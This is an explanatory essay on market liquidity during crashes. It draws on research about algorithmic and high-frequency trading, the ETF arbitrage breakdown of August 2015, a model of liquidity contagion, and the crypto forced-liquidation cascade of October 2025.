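On ordinary days, automation has made trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) provides the best early evidence, using a change at the New York Stock Exchange as a natural experiment. The exchange's specialists and their clerks updated each stock's best bid and offer by hand until software took over, starting with six large companies on 29 January 2003 and reaching the last group of stocks on 27 May.

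Faster quotes helped algorithms far more than they helped people. Electronic messages about the largest companies' shares rose by about 50% as the software was introduced, so the researchers could compare shares that had it with shares that did not have it yet. Their sample covered 1,082 companies from December 2002 to July 2003.

In the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the quoted bid and offer narrowed by 0.50 basis points, compared with an average gap of 5.31 over 2001–2005. The effective spread, which measures the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the bid and offer, narrowed by 0.17 basis points. That saves 17 cents on a $10,000 trade that cost about $3.67 on average by the same measure. The saving is small, but large investors trade billions of dollars' worth of shares. For smaller companies the researchers found no reliable benefit from algorithmic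 trading, possibly because most of those shares switched at the end, leaving little to compare them with.

The savings came mainly from avoiding bad trades. If a trader forgets to lower a bid after bad news, the first person who notices can sell to them at too high a price. Algorithms could cancel such bids in time. Market makers kept part of the gain, as their revenue per trade rose. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to push this revenue down, and suspect that too few firms had good algorithms at first.

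The study offers little evidence about how algorithms behave under stress, because share prices rose and volatility fell during the first part of 2003. Specialists, who had duties to the market, also still handled most trades, so algorithms competed alongside them rather than replacing them. The amount on offer at the best prices shrank a little. Hendershott and colleagues calculated that even large traders still benefited overall, but the automated firms on 15 October also offered a narrow gap between buying and selling prices with smaller orders behind it, in a much more extreme form.

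### One share or many

Voluntary market makers tend to scale back at the same time when conditions are unfavourable, so liquidity shrinks across many shares at once. Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, found this pattern in Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify who placed each order. It held even in the shares of larger companies and among the most active market makers.

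Market makers traded more and earned more when prices were more volatile, contrary to what regulators had assumed, so volatility did not drive them away. They profit when prices bounce back, so the danger to them is a price that keeps moving in one direction. On 15 October, nobody could know until 9:39 which kind of move it was.

The most detailed evidence on extreme moves comes from *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018). The figures here are from the accepted version, which co-author Sokolov reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017). The researchers studied the shares of 40 large US companies on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, using data that marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. They divided the two years into ten-second intervals and picked out the most extreme 0.1% for each share, after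 allowing for market-wide moves. This gave 45,200 extreme moves, averaging 0.48%, about two-thirds of them in September to November 2008.

On average, high-frequency traders traded against these moves, buying 243 more shares than they sold when the price was falling. They did this even when the price never recovered, so they sometimes lost money by trading against real news. They also traded more heavily against the largest moves than against the smallest.

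High-frequency traders' behaviour depended on how many of the 40 stocks were making extreme moves at once. When only one was, they absorbed a net 1,296 shares. When two or more made extreme moves in the same ten seconds, which accounted for 57% of the cases, they traded a net 549 shares per stock in the direction of the move and made it worse, while slower traders took the other side. The effect was about zero with exactly two stocks and harmful with three or more. During a long run of extreme moves in the same stock, high-frequency traders usually supported the price through the first four and then stopped.

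The firms reliably supply liquidity when one share is in trouble, but not when the trouble is general and investors have the fewest alternatives. Brogaard and colleagues could not distinguish individual firms in their data, so some of the 26 may have kept buying while others sold. The data also covered only Nasdaq, which handled 30–40% of the trading in these shares.

The result may also depend on the time window. Using a window of only 1.5 seconds, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) found that high-frequency traders worsened extreme moves in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010, much as they did in mini flash crashes. Both findings could be true if these traders trade in the direction of a price move for the first second or so and against it over the next nine.

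Liquidity can hold up under a looser definition of stress. In a separate essay in the same thesis, Sokolov counted the largest tenth of unbroken runs of price changes in one direction as extreme, and liquidity did not dry up during them. Among 60 large Canadian companies, the best order in the path of the price averaged 2,034 shares during extreme moves and 1,238 during ordinary ones. For large US companies, the averages were 1,216 and 870. Market makers seem to withdraw during rare, widespread moves but supply more liquidity during moderately large ones, because they expect the price to bounce back.

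### Why each firm is right to retreat

A simple formula can express market makers' fear of better-informed counterparties. Suppose a market maker sets its bid h below and its offer h above what it thinks a share is worth. Most customers have no special information, and the market maker earns h per share from them. With probability p, the customer knows that the price is about to move by J, and the market maker loses J − h. It breaks even when (1 − p) × h = p × (J − h), which simplifies to h = p × J.

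If one customer in ten is informed and the price is about to move by 50 cents, h is 5 cents and the full gap between bid and offer is 10 cents. If one in five is informed and the price is about to move by a dollar, h is 20 cents and the gap has to be 40 cents. A market maker that kept its old 10-cent gap would lose an average of 15 cents per share traded.

A firm whose program can cancel an order within a fraction of a millisecond will avoid some informed customers, which lowers its p and lets it keep a narrow gap. It can't avoid all of them, so it also keeps its orders small. A slower dealer can't rely on cancelling in time and has to charge more or leave. This probably explains much of the difference between the two groups on 15 October, and the investigators suggested something similar. Principal trading firms also had no clients whose orders might reveal where demand was coming from,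 so they had to infer it from the orders arriving in the market.

Inventory limits are a separate constraint, and they apply even if no customer is better informed than the firm. A firm willing to lose $10,000 on a position can hold 100,000 shares if the price might move 10 cents before it can sell, but only 20,000 if the price might move 50 cents. Many principal trading firms have little capital and aim to hold almost nothing overnight, so their limits are tight.

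The same arithmetic explains why extreme moves in several shares at once are much worse than an extreme move in one. If ten shares move independently, ten equal positions are about 3.2 times as risky as one (the square root of ten), because gains on some offset losses on others. If all ten fall together, they are ten times as risky, and a firm with a fixed limit must cut each position to about a third. Brogaard and colleagues estimated how much the high-frequency traders stood to lose in the next ten seconds if prices went badly against them. The estimate was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one share was making an extreme move, and more than $5,000 when more than ten were.

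Each retreat also thins the order book, which raises both J and the loss that the next firm might take before it can sell. Staff at the U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies described quick cancellation as rational risk management, but asked whether better average liquidity comes with rare but severe bouts of volatility.

### Whether people did better

Markets also failed when the market makers were people. Cespa and Vives (2023) cite the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 as evidence that sudden collapses with no matching news happened long before electronic market making.

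Until 1992, only primary dealers, firms approved by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, could use the platforms on which dealers trade Treasuries with each other. Principal trading firms arrived in the mid-2000s. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, gaps between bids and offers on these platforms widened sharply, and the dealers' total Treasury positions plunged. Dealers also cut their holdings when yields rose quickly in 2013. On 15 October 2014, some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by telephone to reduce their risk, so human control did not guarantee more liquidity.

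Client relationships can give dealers a reason to keep trading on a bad day, even at a loss. The investigators' data left out dealers' direct trades with clients, where this would show up, so the records from 15 October may make the dealers look worse than they were. Bank-dealers also use algorithms, so the comparison is not strictly between people and programs. There is little evidence that human dealers are more reliable in a crisis, and no strong evidence that they are less reliable.

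### Duties to stay

Exchanges can still require market makers to keep trading, as floor specialists once had to. The Toronto exchange appoints designated market makers on roughly these terms. *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (2012), the earlier version of Anand and Venkataraman's study, found that these designated market makers ease the shortages that arise when other market makers withdraw together.

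The effect of a duty to quote depends heavily on its wording. A duty only to post a bid and an offer achieves almost nothing, as the one-cent stub quotes of May 2010 showed. A limit on the bid-offer spread would have constrained the bank-dealers on 15 October but not the principal trading firms, which kept their spreads narrow anyway. Only a minimum order size would have addressed the main problem that morning, the disappearance of large orders.

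A minimum quote size would also be the most expensive obligation to meet. If a firm had been required to sell $50 million of ten-year notes at 9:33, when the yield was 2.02%, it would have been down about $700,000 by 9:39 but only roughly $130,000 by 9:45. A firm with enough capital could have waited, but a thinly capitalized one might have hit its loss limit when the loss was largest and had to buy the notes back, pushing the price up further. A duty to keep quoting therefore works only for firms that can afford such losses, and exchanges would have to pay them for the risk.

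The rule would need to cover only a few firms. On 15 October the ten most active of the 37 principal trading firms did 94% of that group's trading in the cash market. This concentration makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also means the market's liquidity depends on the risk limits of about ten companies.

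## 24 August 2015: exchange-traded funds and the arbitrage link

On the morning of 24 August 2015, dozens of US exchange-traded funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps quickly, but many stopped that morning. Ten months earlier, large orders had disappeared from a single market, the one for Treasuries, but this time the connection between markets also failed.

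### How arbitrage keeps a fund near its value

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of assets, often all the shares in an index, and the fund's own shares trade at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. That price stays close to the value of the basket because certain large financial firms, called authorised participants, can deal directly with the fund's manager. They can deliver the basket and receive new fund shares (creation), or return fund shares and receive the basket (redemption).

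Suppose the basket behind each fund share is worth $50.00 and the manager exchanges fund shares in blocks of 50,000. If heavy selling pushes the fund's share price down to $49.80, an authorised participant can buy 50,000 fund shares for $2,490,000 and sell the matching basket for $2,500,000. It then redeems the fund shares for the basket, delivers the basket to its buyers and keeps $10,000 minus trading costs. These trades also raise the fund's price and lower the basket's, so the two may meet at around $49.90. If the fund's price rises to $50.20 instead, the participant buys the basket, exchanges it for new fund shares and sells them.

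Traders without the right to redeem can do almost the same thing. *Do ETFs increase the commonality in liquidity* describes how high-frequency traders buy a fund and sell short its main holdings, or the reverse, to profit from the gap between their prices.

In normal times this benefits almost everyone who uses the fund. An investor can buy a stake in 500 companies in one trade, at close to a fair price, without checking what each company is worth. At the end of 2014, US exchanges listed 1,664 exchange-traded products, most of them ETFs, worth just over $2 trillion in total, according to the SEC.

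### The opening

The main source for the morning's events is *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary.

Worries about global growth had already pushed down markets abroad. Before US shares opened at 9:30 a.m., the E-mini fell by 5%, the most the exchange allowed at that hour, and the exchange paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price.

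Order books are usually thin just after the opening, but on 24 August the number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products. Trading volume in both was more than five times its usual level. The SEC's staff inferred that many sellers cared little about the price they got.

Shares in 21 of the 41 largest companies also fell by at least 10% at some point in the day, but the most extreme falls were concentrated in funds. In National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*, the law firm Vedder Price quotes the SEC's finding that 19.2% of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more, compared with 4.7% of company shares.

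Under rules introduced after the Flash Crash, exchanges pause trading in a single share or fund for at least five minutes when its price moves too far. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* puts the number of these halts on 24 August at 1,278, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

The Guggenheim Equal Weight S&P 500 ETF (RSP) was one of the worst-hit funds. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* reports an estimate by Dave Nadig, an analyst at the data firm FactSet, that RSP traded below $50 although its holdings were never worth less than $71 per fund share. Anyone who sold 1,000 shares at $50 therefore received at least $21,000 less than the underlying holdings were worth. According to FactSet, exchanges halted RSP ten times within an hour, four times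 as it fell and six times as it recovered, and people could trade it for only about two and a half minutes of that hour.

### Stale prices

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and the process was slow that morning. The exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other venues were already trading the same shares, but the official S&P 500 index uses prices from the exchange where each share is listed. Until the NYSE opened a share, the index counted it at Friday's closing price.

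If half of an index by value has opened 10% lower and the other half still shows Friday's prices, the index appears to have fallen by 5%. Something like this happened on 24 August, when SPY's holdings fell by 8%, measured by the latest trades on all venues, but the official index never fell more than 5.2%. A 7% drop in the official index would have triggered a market-wide pause, so none occurred, and nobody knows whether one would have helped.

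Arbitrageurs had a harder version of the same problem. Suppose a fund's basket was worth $50 on Friday. Half of it has opened 6% lower and is worth $23.50, and the other half hasn't opened on its main exchange. The basket is worth $48.50 if the unopened half is unchanged, but $43.50 if that half has lost 20%. A fund trading at $45 could be 7% too cheap or 3% too expensive, and an arbitrageur who buys it may struggle to sell the matching shares.

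In an October 2015 paper that Hedge Fund Alpha partly reprints, BlackRock, which issues the iShares funds, attributed the disruption mainly to a breakdown in arbitrage. It said that many market makers stopped arbitraging US share funds because they couldn't rely on the prices of the shares. Some prices that usually move together had diverged, which made the firms' pricing models less reliable. Market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, as they had in 2010. After each halt they had to restart their pricing systems by hand, and many didn't have enough staff to do it.

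The halts slowed the recovery because arbitrageurs could not buy underpriced funds while trading in them was suspended. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. A rule designed for problems in individual shares was stopping trading in hundreds of funds at once.

### Were late openings to blame?

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds, and said that senior executives at two exchange companies agreed. Like BlackRock, ICI had an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is at least partly right, because most funds traded without a halt, including many similar to the ones that had problems.

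However, the SEC's staff pointed out that QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, fell about as far below the value of its holdings as a large S&P 500 fund did. QQQ holds no NYSE-listed shares, and Nasdaq opened its listed stocks on time, so late openings could explain QQQ's discount only indirectly, by making traders nervous about the market as a whole.

The S&P 500 funds provide a second reason for doubt. SPY and BlackRock's IVV hold shares in the same 500 companies, but SPY traded above the value of its holdings until 9:37, while IVV traded well below that value until 9:43. A trader could have profited by buying IVV and selling SPY without knowing the price of any share the funds held. The gap still lasted for minutes, so missing share prices can't have been the only obstacle.

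In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared 926 funds, 231 of which had at least one halt. They found that a surge in trading and a shortage of orders each made a halt more likely. Halts were five times as common in the quarter of funds whose order books had shrunk most as in the quarter whose books had shrunk least. Among S&P 500 funds, IVV's order book in the first minute of trading was about a fortieth of its usual size, while VOO's was about a tenth, and VOO had no halt.

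The best predictor of a halt was how closely a fund followed the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to have a halt as the quarter that followed it least, even though shares in the S&P 500 are among the easiest to trade. People who want to get out of US shares quickly will sell these funds, and automated trading is also heaviest in them. Gerig and Murphy could not tell which of these mattered, because public data did not show who had sold or withdrawn.

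They also report that their model perfectly separates 20 very similar funds into those with a halt and those without. This is weak evidence that the model can predict halts, because it was fitted to data that included those funds and the scores on either side of the dividing line were almost identical. Across all 926 funds, the model explained about a fifth of the variation in halts.

### The same link on 6 May 2010

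Arbitrage can also spread trouble between markets when it works as intended. On 6 May 2010, arbitrageurs carried the selling from the E-mini to SPY and the shares in the index.

This is usually useful. Suppose four equally deep markets trade the same asset, and a sale would push the price down by 4% if it all took place in one of them. If arbitrageurs spread it evenly, each market absorbs a quarter of it and falls by about 1%. The seller gets a much better price, but three markets that had nothing to do with the sale also fall. On a calm day that hardly matters, but if a 1% fall sets off stop orders or makes market makers withdraw, the sale now does so in all four markets.

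Without arbitrage, a seller has to find all the buyers in one market, as Menkveld and Yueshen think happened during the Flash Crash. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares differed between exchanges shortly before the plunge, and that the shares for which arbitrage failed first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-mini contracts for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for the equivalent amount of SPY.

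The mutual fund company sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the link had weakened. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value. This suggests that an execution algorithm should check whether arbitrage is still working, as well as how much others are trading.

Yueshen proposes tracking price differences between exchanges, which might give three to ten minutes' warning of a crash. The evidence comes from one day, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for the broken link "suggestive". Arbitrage may also fail because prices have become too volatile, in which case the gaps would be a symptom of trouble that had already started. The gaps would be useful as a warning only if they were rare on days without a crash.

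Their account seems to conflict with the regulators' view that arbitrageurs carried the fall into the stock market. Both can be right if the arbitrage link weakened but did not break. Trouble can also spread without arbitrage trades if market makers in one asset watch the price of another and react to it.

### Learning from each other's prices

Cespa and Foucault (2014), in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes*, model this second route. An earlier version, *Learning from Prices, Liquidity Spillovers, and Market Segmentation* (2011), sets out two assets, D and F, with separate groups of market makers. Their values are:

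v(D) = δ(D) + d × δ(F) + η

v(F) = δ(D) + δ(F)

Market makers in D know δ(D), and those in F know δ(F), so each group can learn the factor it doesn't know from the other's price. The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much D's value depends on F's factor, and η is a risk nobody can learn about. Other people also trade for reasons unrelated to value, which moves prices and makes them less informative.

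Suppose D's market makers see F's price drop. If F is very liquid, the drop probably reflects news, because an ordinary sale would hardly have moved the price. If F is illiquid, one uninformed seller could have caused the drop, so D's market makers know less about what their own asset is worth. They therefore take more risk with each trade and demand a bigger discount before they buy. This makes D less liquid, so F's market makers learn less from D's price, and F becomes less liquid in turn.

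Let B be how far a price moves when an uninformed trader sells one unit, so a higher B means less liquidity. If every market maker watches the other price, d is 1, and the two factors and the uninformed trading in each market all have a variance of 1, the model reduces to two equations:

B(D) = (σ² + w(D)) / γ, where w(D) = B(F)² / (1 + B(F)²)

B(F) = w(F) / γ, where w(F) = B(D)² / (1 + B(D)²)

Here γ is the market makers' tolerance for risk and σ² is the variance of η. Each w is the share of uncertainty about the missing factor that remains after market makers see the other market's price. A w is 0 if the other market is perfectly liquid, one half if that market's B is 1, and close to 1 if that market is very illiquid. The table shows the most liquid outcome the equations allow when γ is 0.4.

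| Risk nobody can learn about (σ²) | Price move per unit sold, D | Price move per unit sold, F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.09 | 2.26 | 2.09 |

The first increase in risk makes D about 1.5 times as illiquid. The second, equally small increase makes D more than eleven times as illiquid and F more than twenty times, although F's own risk hasn't changed. This is the liquidity crash in the paper's title. If market makers were twice as tolerant of risk (γ = 0.8), liquidity would decline smoothly.

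The same conditions can also produce two different outcomes. With σ² at 0.05, D's price move could be 0.13 or about 2.15. If each group expects the other market to be illiquid, it quotes cautiously, which makes both markets illiquid. Liquidity could therefore vanish with no visible cause, which would be consistent with an episode like 15 October 2014.

Unlike the forced sales of August 2007, this process can occur without borrowed money or a shared lender, even between two groups of market makers that are well funded and hold completely different assets. But each group must learn from the other's prices. Futures dealers can learn little from the price of a single share, so trouble in that share should rarely spread back to them.

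When only a few market makers watch the price of the other asset, they can make the market less liquid overall. They avoid bad trades, which leaves more of those trades for the other market makers, who then quote more cautiously.

The model is hard to test because shared losses and tighter lending often occur at the same time. Cespa and Foucault suggest testing it by studying changes in how easily dealers can see other prices, such as when a market starts publishing its trades. The model fits some of what happened on 24 August, when market makers faced prices they could not trust and traded less. But the late openings made prices uninformative in a different way, by leaving some out of date.

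A false signal can start the process as easily as a real one. CFA Institute's *Signal Failure* (2013), a summary of the research, cites computer glitches and badly executed large trades as examples. It also notes that Cespa and Foucault propose circuit breakers that respond to a loss of liquidity as well as to falling prices. In a later model, Cespa and Vives find that traders are better off overall when they can see more of the order flow and when more dealers are always present.

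### Fund ownership and volatility

Arbitrage also affects shares on ordinary days. When someone sells a large stake in an S&P 500 fund because they need cash, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell small amounts of stock in all 500 companies. A company's share price can then fall slightly although nothing has changed at the company and none of its own shareholders wanted to sell.

If this happens often, shares that funds own heavily should move together more and be more volatile. Economists have found evidence of both. *Do ETFs increase the commonality in liquidity* argues that arbitrage also makes these shares become easy or hard to sell at the same time. This would weaken one of the main protections for investors who need cash in a crisis, which is that at least some of their shares may still be easy to sell.

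ETFs don't choose their holdings at random, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Shares in a popular index attract ETFs, but also futures arbitrageurs and other institutions that trade the whole index. A convincing study therefore has to compare ownership by ETFs with ownership by other institutions.

Greater volatility is not always harmful. An investor who learns that interest rates will rise may sell an index fund, and arbitrage then brings that news into hundreds of share prices faster than separate trades would. Price moves caused by news should last, while those caused by an investor who needed cash should reverse once buyers return.

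## 10 October 2025: forced liquidations in crypto markets

On the evening of Friday 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed leveraged positions with a reported value of about $19 billion, most of them within an hour. These exchanges trade around the clock, allow far more leverage than regulated futures markets, and have no market-wide pause. The episode is therefore the closest thing to a control case for the earlier crashes, but an imperfect one because several of these conditions differed at once.

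### Perpetual futures and forced sales

Most of the positions were in perpetual futures. Unlike an ordinary futures contract, a perpetual future has no fixed end date on which its price has to meet the price of the underlying asset. Instead, the exchange makes buyers pay sellers when the contract trades above the coin's price, and sellers pay buyers when it trades below, which draws the two prices together.

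High leverage attracts traders to crypto exchanges. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts the maximum at 125:1 on some of them, compared with about 10:1 to 15:1 for share-index futures at the CME.

Suppose a trader buys one coin's worth of perpetual futures at 100,000 and deposits 10,000 as security, known as margin. The exchange requires the trader's remaining margin to stay above 5% of the position's current value. At a price of P, the trader has P − 90,000 left, which equals 5% of P when P is 90,000 / 0.95, or about 94,700. The exchange's software then sells the position automatically. If the trader had deposited 20,000, the sale would happen at about 84,200.

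The exchange sells early to leave room for a bad sale price. If it gets more than 90,000 for the position, the trader's margin covers the loss. If the market is falling so fast that the best available price is 88,000, the loss is 12,000 and someone else has to cover the remaining 2,000.

The forced sale also pushes the price towards the level at which the next trader's position is sold, much as the funds' sales did in August 2007. But those funds had hours or days to decide how much to sell, whereas here a rule sets the amount immediately.

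### From the tariff news to the low

President Trump announced plans for a "massive increase" in tariffs on Chinese goods at about 11 a.m. in New York (15:00 UTC). The S&P 500 fell by as much as 3.8% and the Nasdaq-100 by more than 4.7%, according to *Anddd it's Gone* (Cipolaro, 2025), a letter from the bitcoin firm NYDIG. Crypto prices drifted down for hours before they collapsed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
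|---|---|
| About 15:00 | First tariff announcement |
| 20:00 | US stock exchanges close |
| 20:50 | Mass liquidations begin |
| 21:15 | Peak minute, with $3.21 billion of positions closed |
| 21:16–21:27 | The exchange Hyperliquid closes winning positions |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their low on Binance, the largest crypto exchange |
| After 21:36 | Severe mispricing of three tokens on Binance |
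| 21:44 | Order books for bitcoin perpetuals are at their thinnest |

The 20:50, 21:15 and 21:44 entries come from *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds*, an analysis by the crypto data firm Amberdata. Amberdata finds the wait of more than five hours puzzling. A likely explanation is that the details of the tariffs, including the threatened rate of 100%, came out only much later in the day. By then the stock market had closed, so crypto exchanges were one of the few places where worried investors could still sell.

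Bitcoin fell about 15% from its starting level at the worst point. Smaller coins fell much further, with XRP down 51% and UNI down 70%. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that ATOM briefly went from $4 to $0.001 on Binance. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), Binance said that years-old resting orders had contributed to some of these falls. Presumably nobody expected these bids to be filled, as with the one-cent stub quotes of May 2010, but sell orders reached them because no other bids were left.

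The total value of orders within 0.5% of the middle price of bitcoin perpetuals across seven exchanges fell from $103.6 million to $1.2 million. The gap between the best bid and offer widened from 0.02 to 26 basis points.

### Mispriced collateral on Binance

Binance let traders post margin in cash or in tokens, including USDe, which is meant to be worth about a dollar. That evening USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while it traded at $0.92 to $0.95 on other large exchanges. Binance valued the token from its own order book instead of an average across exchanges, so a shortage of buyers on Binance lowered the official value of its customers' collateral.

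If the trader in the example had posted 10,000 USDe, a valuation of $0.65 would have cut the margin to 6,500. The error in USDe's price would have triggered the forced sale at about 98,400 instead of 94,700, after the coin had fallen only 1.6%.

Some in the industry blame this for the whole crash. CoinGecko describes a public feud in January 2026, when the chief executive of the rival exchange OKX blamed "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies". Binance had already rejected the charge in its October 2025 *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, which argued that prices had bottomed out at 21:20–21:21, a quarter of an hour before the severe mispricing. It nevertheless paid about $283 million to users whose collateral had lost its value. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports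 a further $300 million for other customers.

Binance chose the times and the word "severe", so smaller pricing errors may have begun earlier. Amberdata lists a "collateral crash" at 20:50 as the trigger, but about 79% of the liquidations it recorded came before 21:30, which supports Binance's sequence of events. The mispricing probably made the later stages of the fall worse for Binance's customers but did not start it.

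### Closing the winners' positions

When a forced sale leaves a loss that the trader's margin can't cover, the exchange's insurance fund pays. If the fund is not enough, most crypto exchanges use auto-deleveraging (ADL), a rule that closes winning traders' positions to cover the losers' debts.

In the example, the position can be sold only at 88,000, leaving a shortfall of 2,000. Another trader sold one coin's worth at 100,000 and is now 12,000 ahead. The exchange closes both positions against each other at 90,000, the price at which the loser's margin runs out. The winner keeps 10,000 of the profit and gives up the other 2,000, which covers the shortfall, so the exchange owes nothing.

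On most exchanges the rule starts with the traders whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in regulated futures markets, can also take some of the winners' gains after a default, but they do it through their member firms, largely by hand, and leave disputes to the courts. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* that crypto exchanges act quickly because their customers are pseudonymous and can withdraw at any time, so an exchange that waited to share out a loss might face a run.

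Hyperliquid records every forced trade on a public blockchain, so it is the only large exchange where outsiders can reconstruct the process. In twelve minutes it closed about $2.1 billion of positions through 34,983 auto-deleveraging (ADL) trades that affected 19,337 accounts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a similar total of $2.05 billion. Chitra estimates that the losing traders' debts were about $100 million and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from the winning traders than it needed. He revised these figures after critics pointed out that ADL takes only a trader's profits, not the deposit.

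Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, disagrees. Tikta reports in the newsletter Unchained Daily that Yan claims users gained hundreds of millions of dollars from these closures. Both could be right, because Chitra compares what winners lost with what was needed to cover the debts at the time, while a trader who had bet on a fall and was forced out near the low also avoided losses when prices rebounded.

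Market makers were hurt in a different way, because their winning positions were hedges. Suppose a market maker owns one coin and has sold one coin's worth of perpetuals. If the price drops from 100,000 to 90,000, the market maker loses 10,000 on the coin and gains 10,000 on the perpetuals. If ADL then closes the perpetuals and the price falls to 85,000, the market maker loses another 5,000 with no offsetting gain. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that this happened to market makers on 10 October, and the law firm Seward & Kissel notes that a trader left unhedged may then be liquidated.

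A market maker in that position has good reason to sell the coin and stop quoting. The order books were thinnest 17 minutes after Hyperliquid's closures ended. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, since market makers had many other reasons to leave.

### What the $19 billion counts

The headline figure of about $19.1 billion, across 1.6 million traders, comes from the data firm CoinGlass, which added up the liquidations that exchanges reported. In Cipolaro's breakdown, $16.7 billion were bets on rising prices and $2.5 billion were bets on falling prices.

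The total is the combined size of the liquidated positions, although news reports often call it money lost, as does Cipolaro. In the example, the forced sale would add about 94,700 to the total, but the trader can lose at most 10,000. If the average leverage was 10:1, traders lost around $2 billion of margin.

The total is uncertain. According to ForkLog, a crypto news site, Yan said that Binance and some other exchanges publish only one liquidation per second, however many occur, and that the true number could at times be 100 times higher. Yan had a motive to say this, because CoinGlass reported over $10 billion of liquidations on his exchange and $2.4 billion on Binance. But CoinGlass also said that the real total was "likely much higher".

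Amberdata counted only $9.9 billion, on nine exchanges over 14 hours. Overcounting is also easy, because Hyperliquid's records label both sides of each forced trade as a liquidation. Garcia Seuma (2026) warns in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* that a careless sum therefore doubles the total. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper in the same series, reports that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation files. Without them, nobody outside the exchange can settle the total.

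### How strong was the feedback?

Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's records to measure how far the forced sales of bitcoin fed on themselves. The feedback ratio is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling sets off:

ratio = (price fall per dollar sold) × (forced sales per unit of price fall)

Between 20:50 and 21:20, a forced sale of $100 million lowered the price by about 0.33%, which triggered about $20 million more in forced sales. Each round of forced sales was therefore about a fifth the size of the one before, a ratio of 0.2, and the later rounds together added only about a quarter to the initial sale. At a ratio of 1 or more, forced sales would not die out, as with the ten funds in the August 2007 example. Garcia Seuma's other estimate of the ratio, based on the total amount sold, is 0.12.

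This suggests a large shock to many positions at once rather than a long chain reaction. About 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 came in the first 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop, which takes over failing positions without sending them to the order book, absorbed 63% of it. In the worst minute, only $64 million of $641 million reached the order book. Without the backstop, the ratio would presumably have been higher.

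The estimate covers only Hyperliquid, however, and a fall in bitcoin's price there also triggers sales elsewhere. If Hyperliquid held a quarter of all the positions at risk, and prices moved together everywhere, a ratio of 0.2 there would mean a ratio of 0.8 for the whole market, which would multiply an initial sale by five. Garcia Seuma does not determine the market-wide ratio.

### Leverage or the lack of a pause?

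On a simple comparison, regulated markets did better. Shares fell by under 5% and bitcoin by about 15%. Outstanding bitcoin futures contracts fell 4.4% at the CME and 17.6% on offshore exchanges. By 03:00 the next morning bitcoin had regained just over half of its fall, but it lost another 5.6% in the following week, according to CF Benchmarks' *Weekly Index Highlights, October 20, 2025* (2025). The E-mini recovered in less than half an hour in May 2010, but it had fallen without any matching news, whereas in October 2025 a 100% tariff gave investors a reason to value risky assets less.

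Circuit breakers can't explain why the stock market was calmer, because the S&P 500 never came close to the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide pause, and the exchanges had been closed for 50 minutes when the liquidations began. Regulated order books don't necessarily hold up better under stress either. The E-mini's order book did not in 2010.

CME's bitcoin futures did not then trade at weekends, and their Friday session ended at 21:00, fifteen minutes before the worst minute, so traders there happened to get a two-day pause. The smaller fall in CME contracts may reflect that pause, lower leverage, or more cautious customers.

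Comparing markets that all trade around the clock is more informative. On the exchanges that Amberdata covers, the value of outstanding perpetuals fell by 25.8%, while that of futures with an end date fell by only 8.2%. Aave, an automated lending service that requires collateral worth more than the loan, liquidated $180 million, about 0.25% of the $72 billion on the platform. Automated markets that never close could evidently survive the crash when leverage was low.

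Leverage therefore seems to explain more of the damage than the missing pause, because it determined how many positions had to be sold after a fall of a given size. But across seven crypto crashes since 2022, Garcia Seuma found that neither the amount of leverage beforehand nor the thinness of the order book predicted how severe a crash would be. Severity may depend on how many positions have liquidation prices just below the current price, which the older data don't include.

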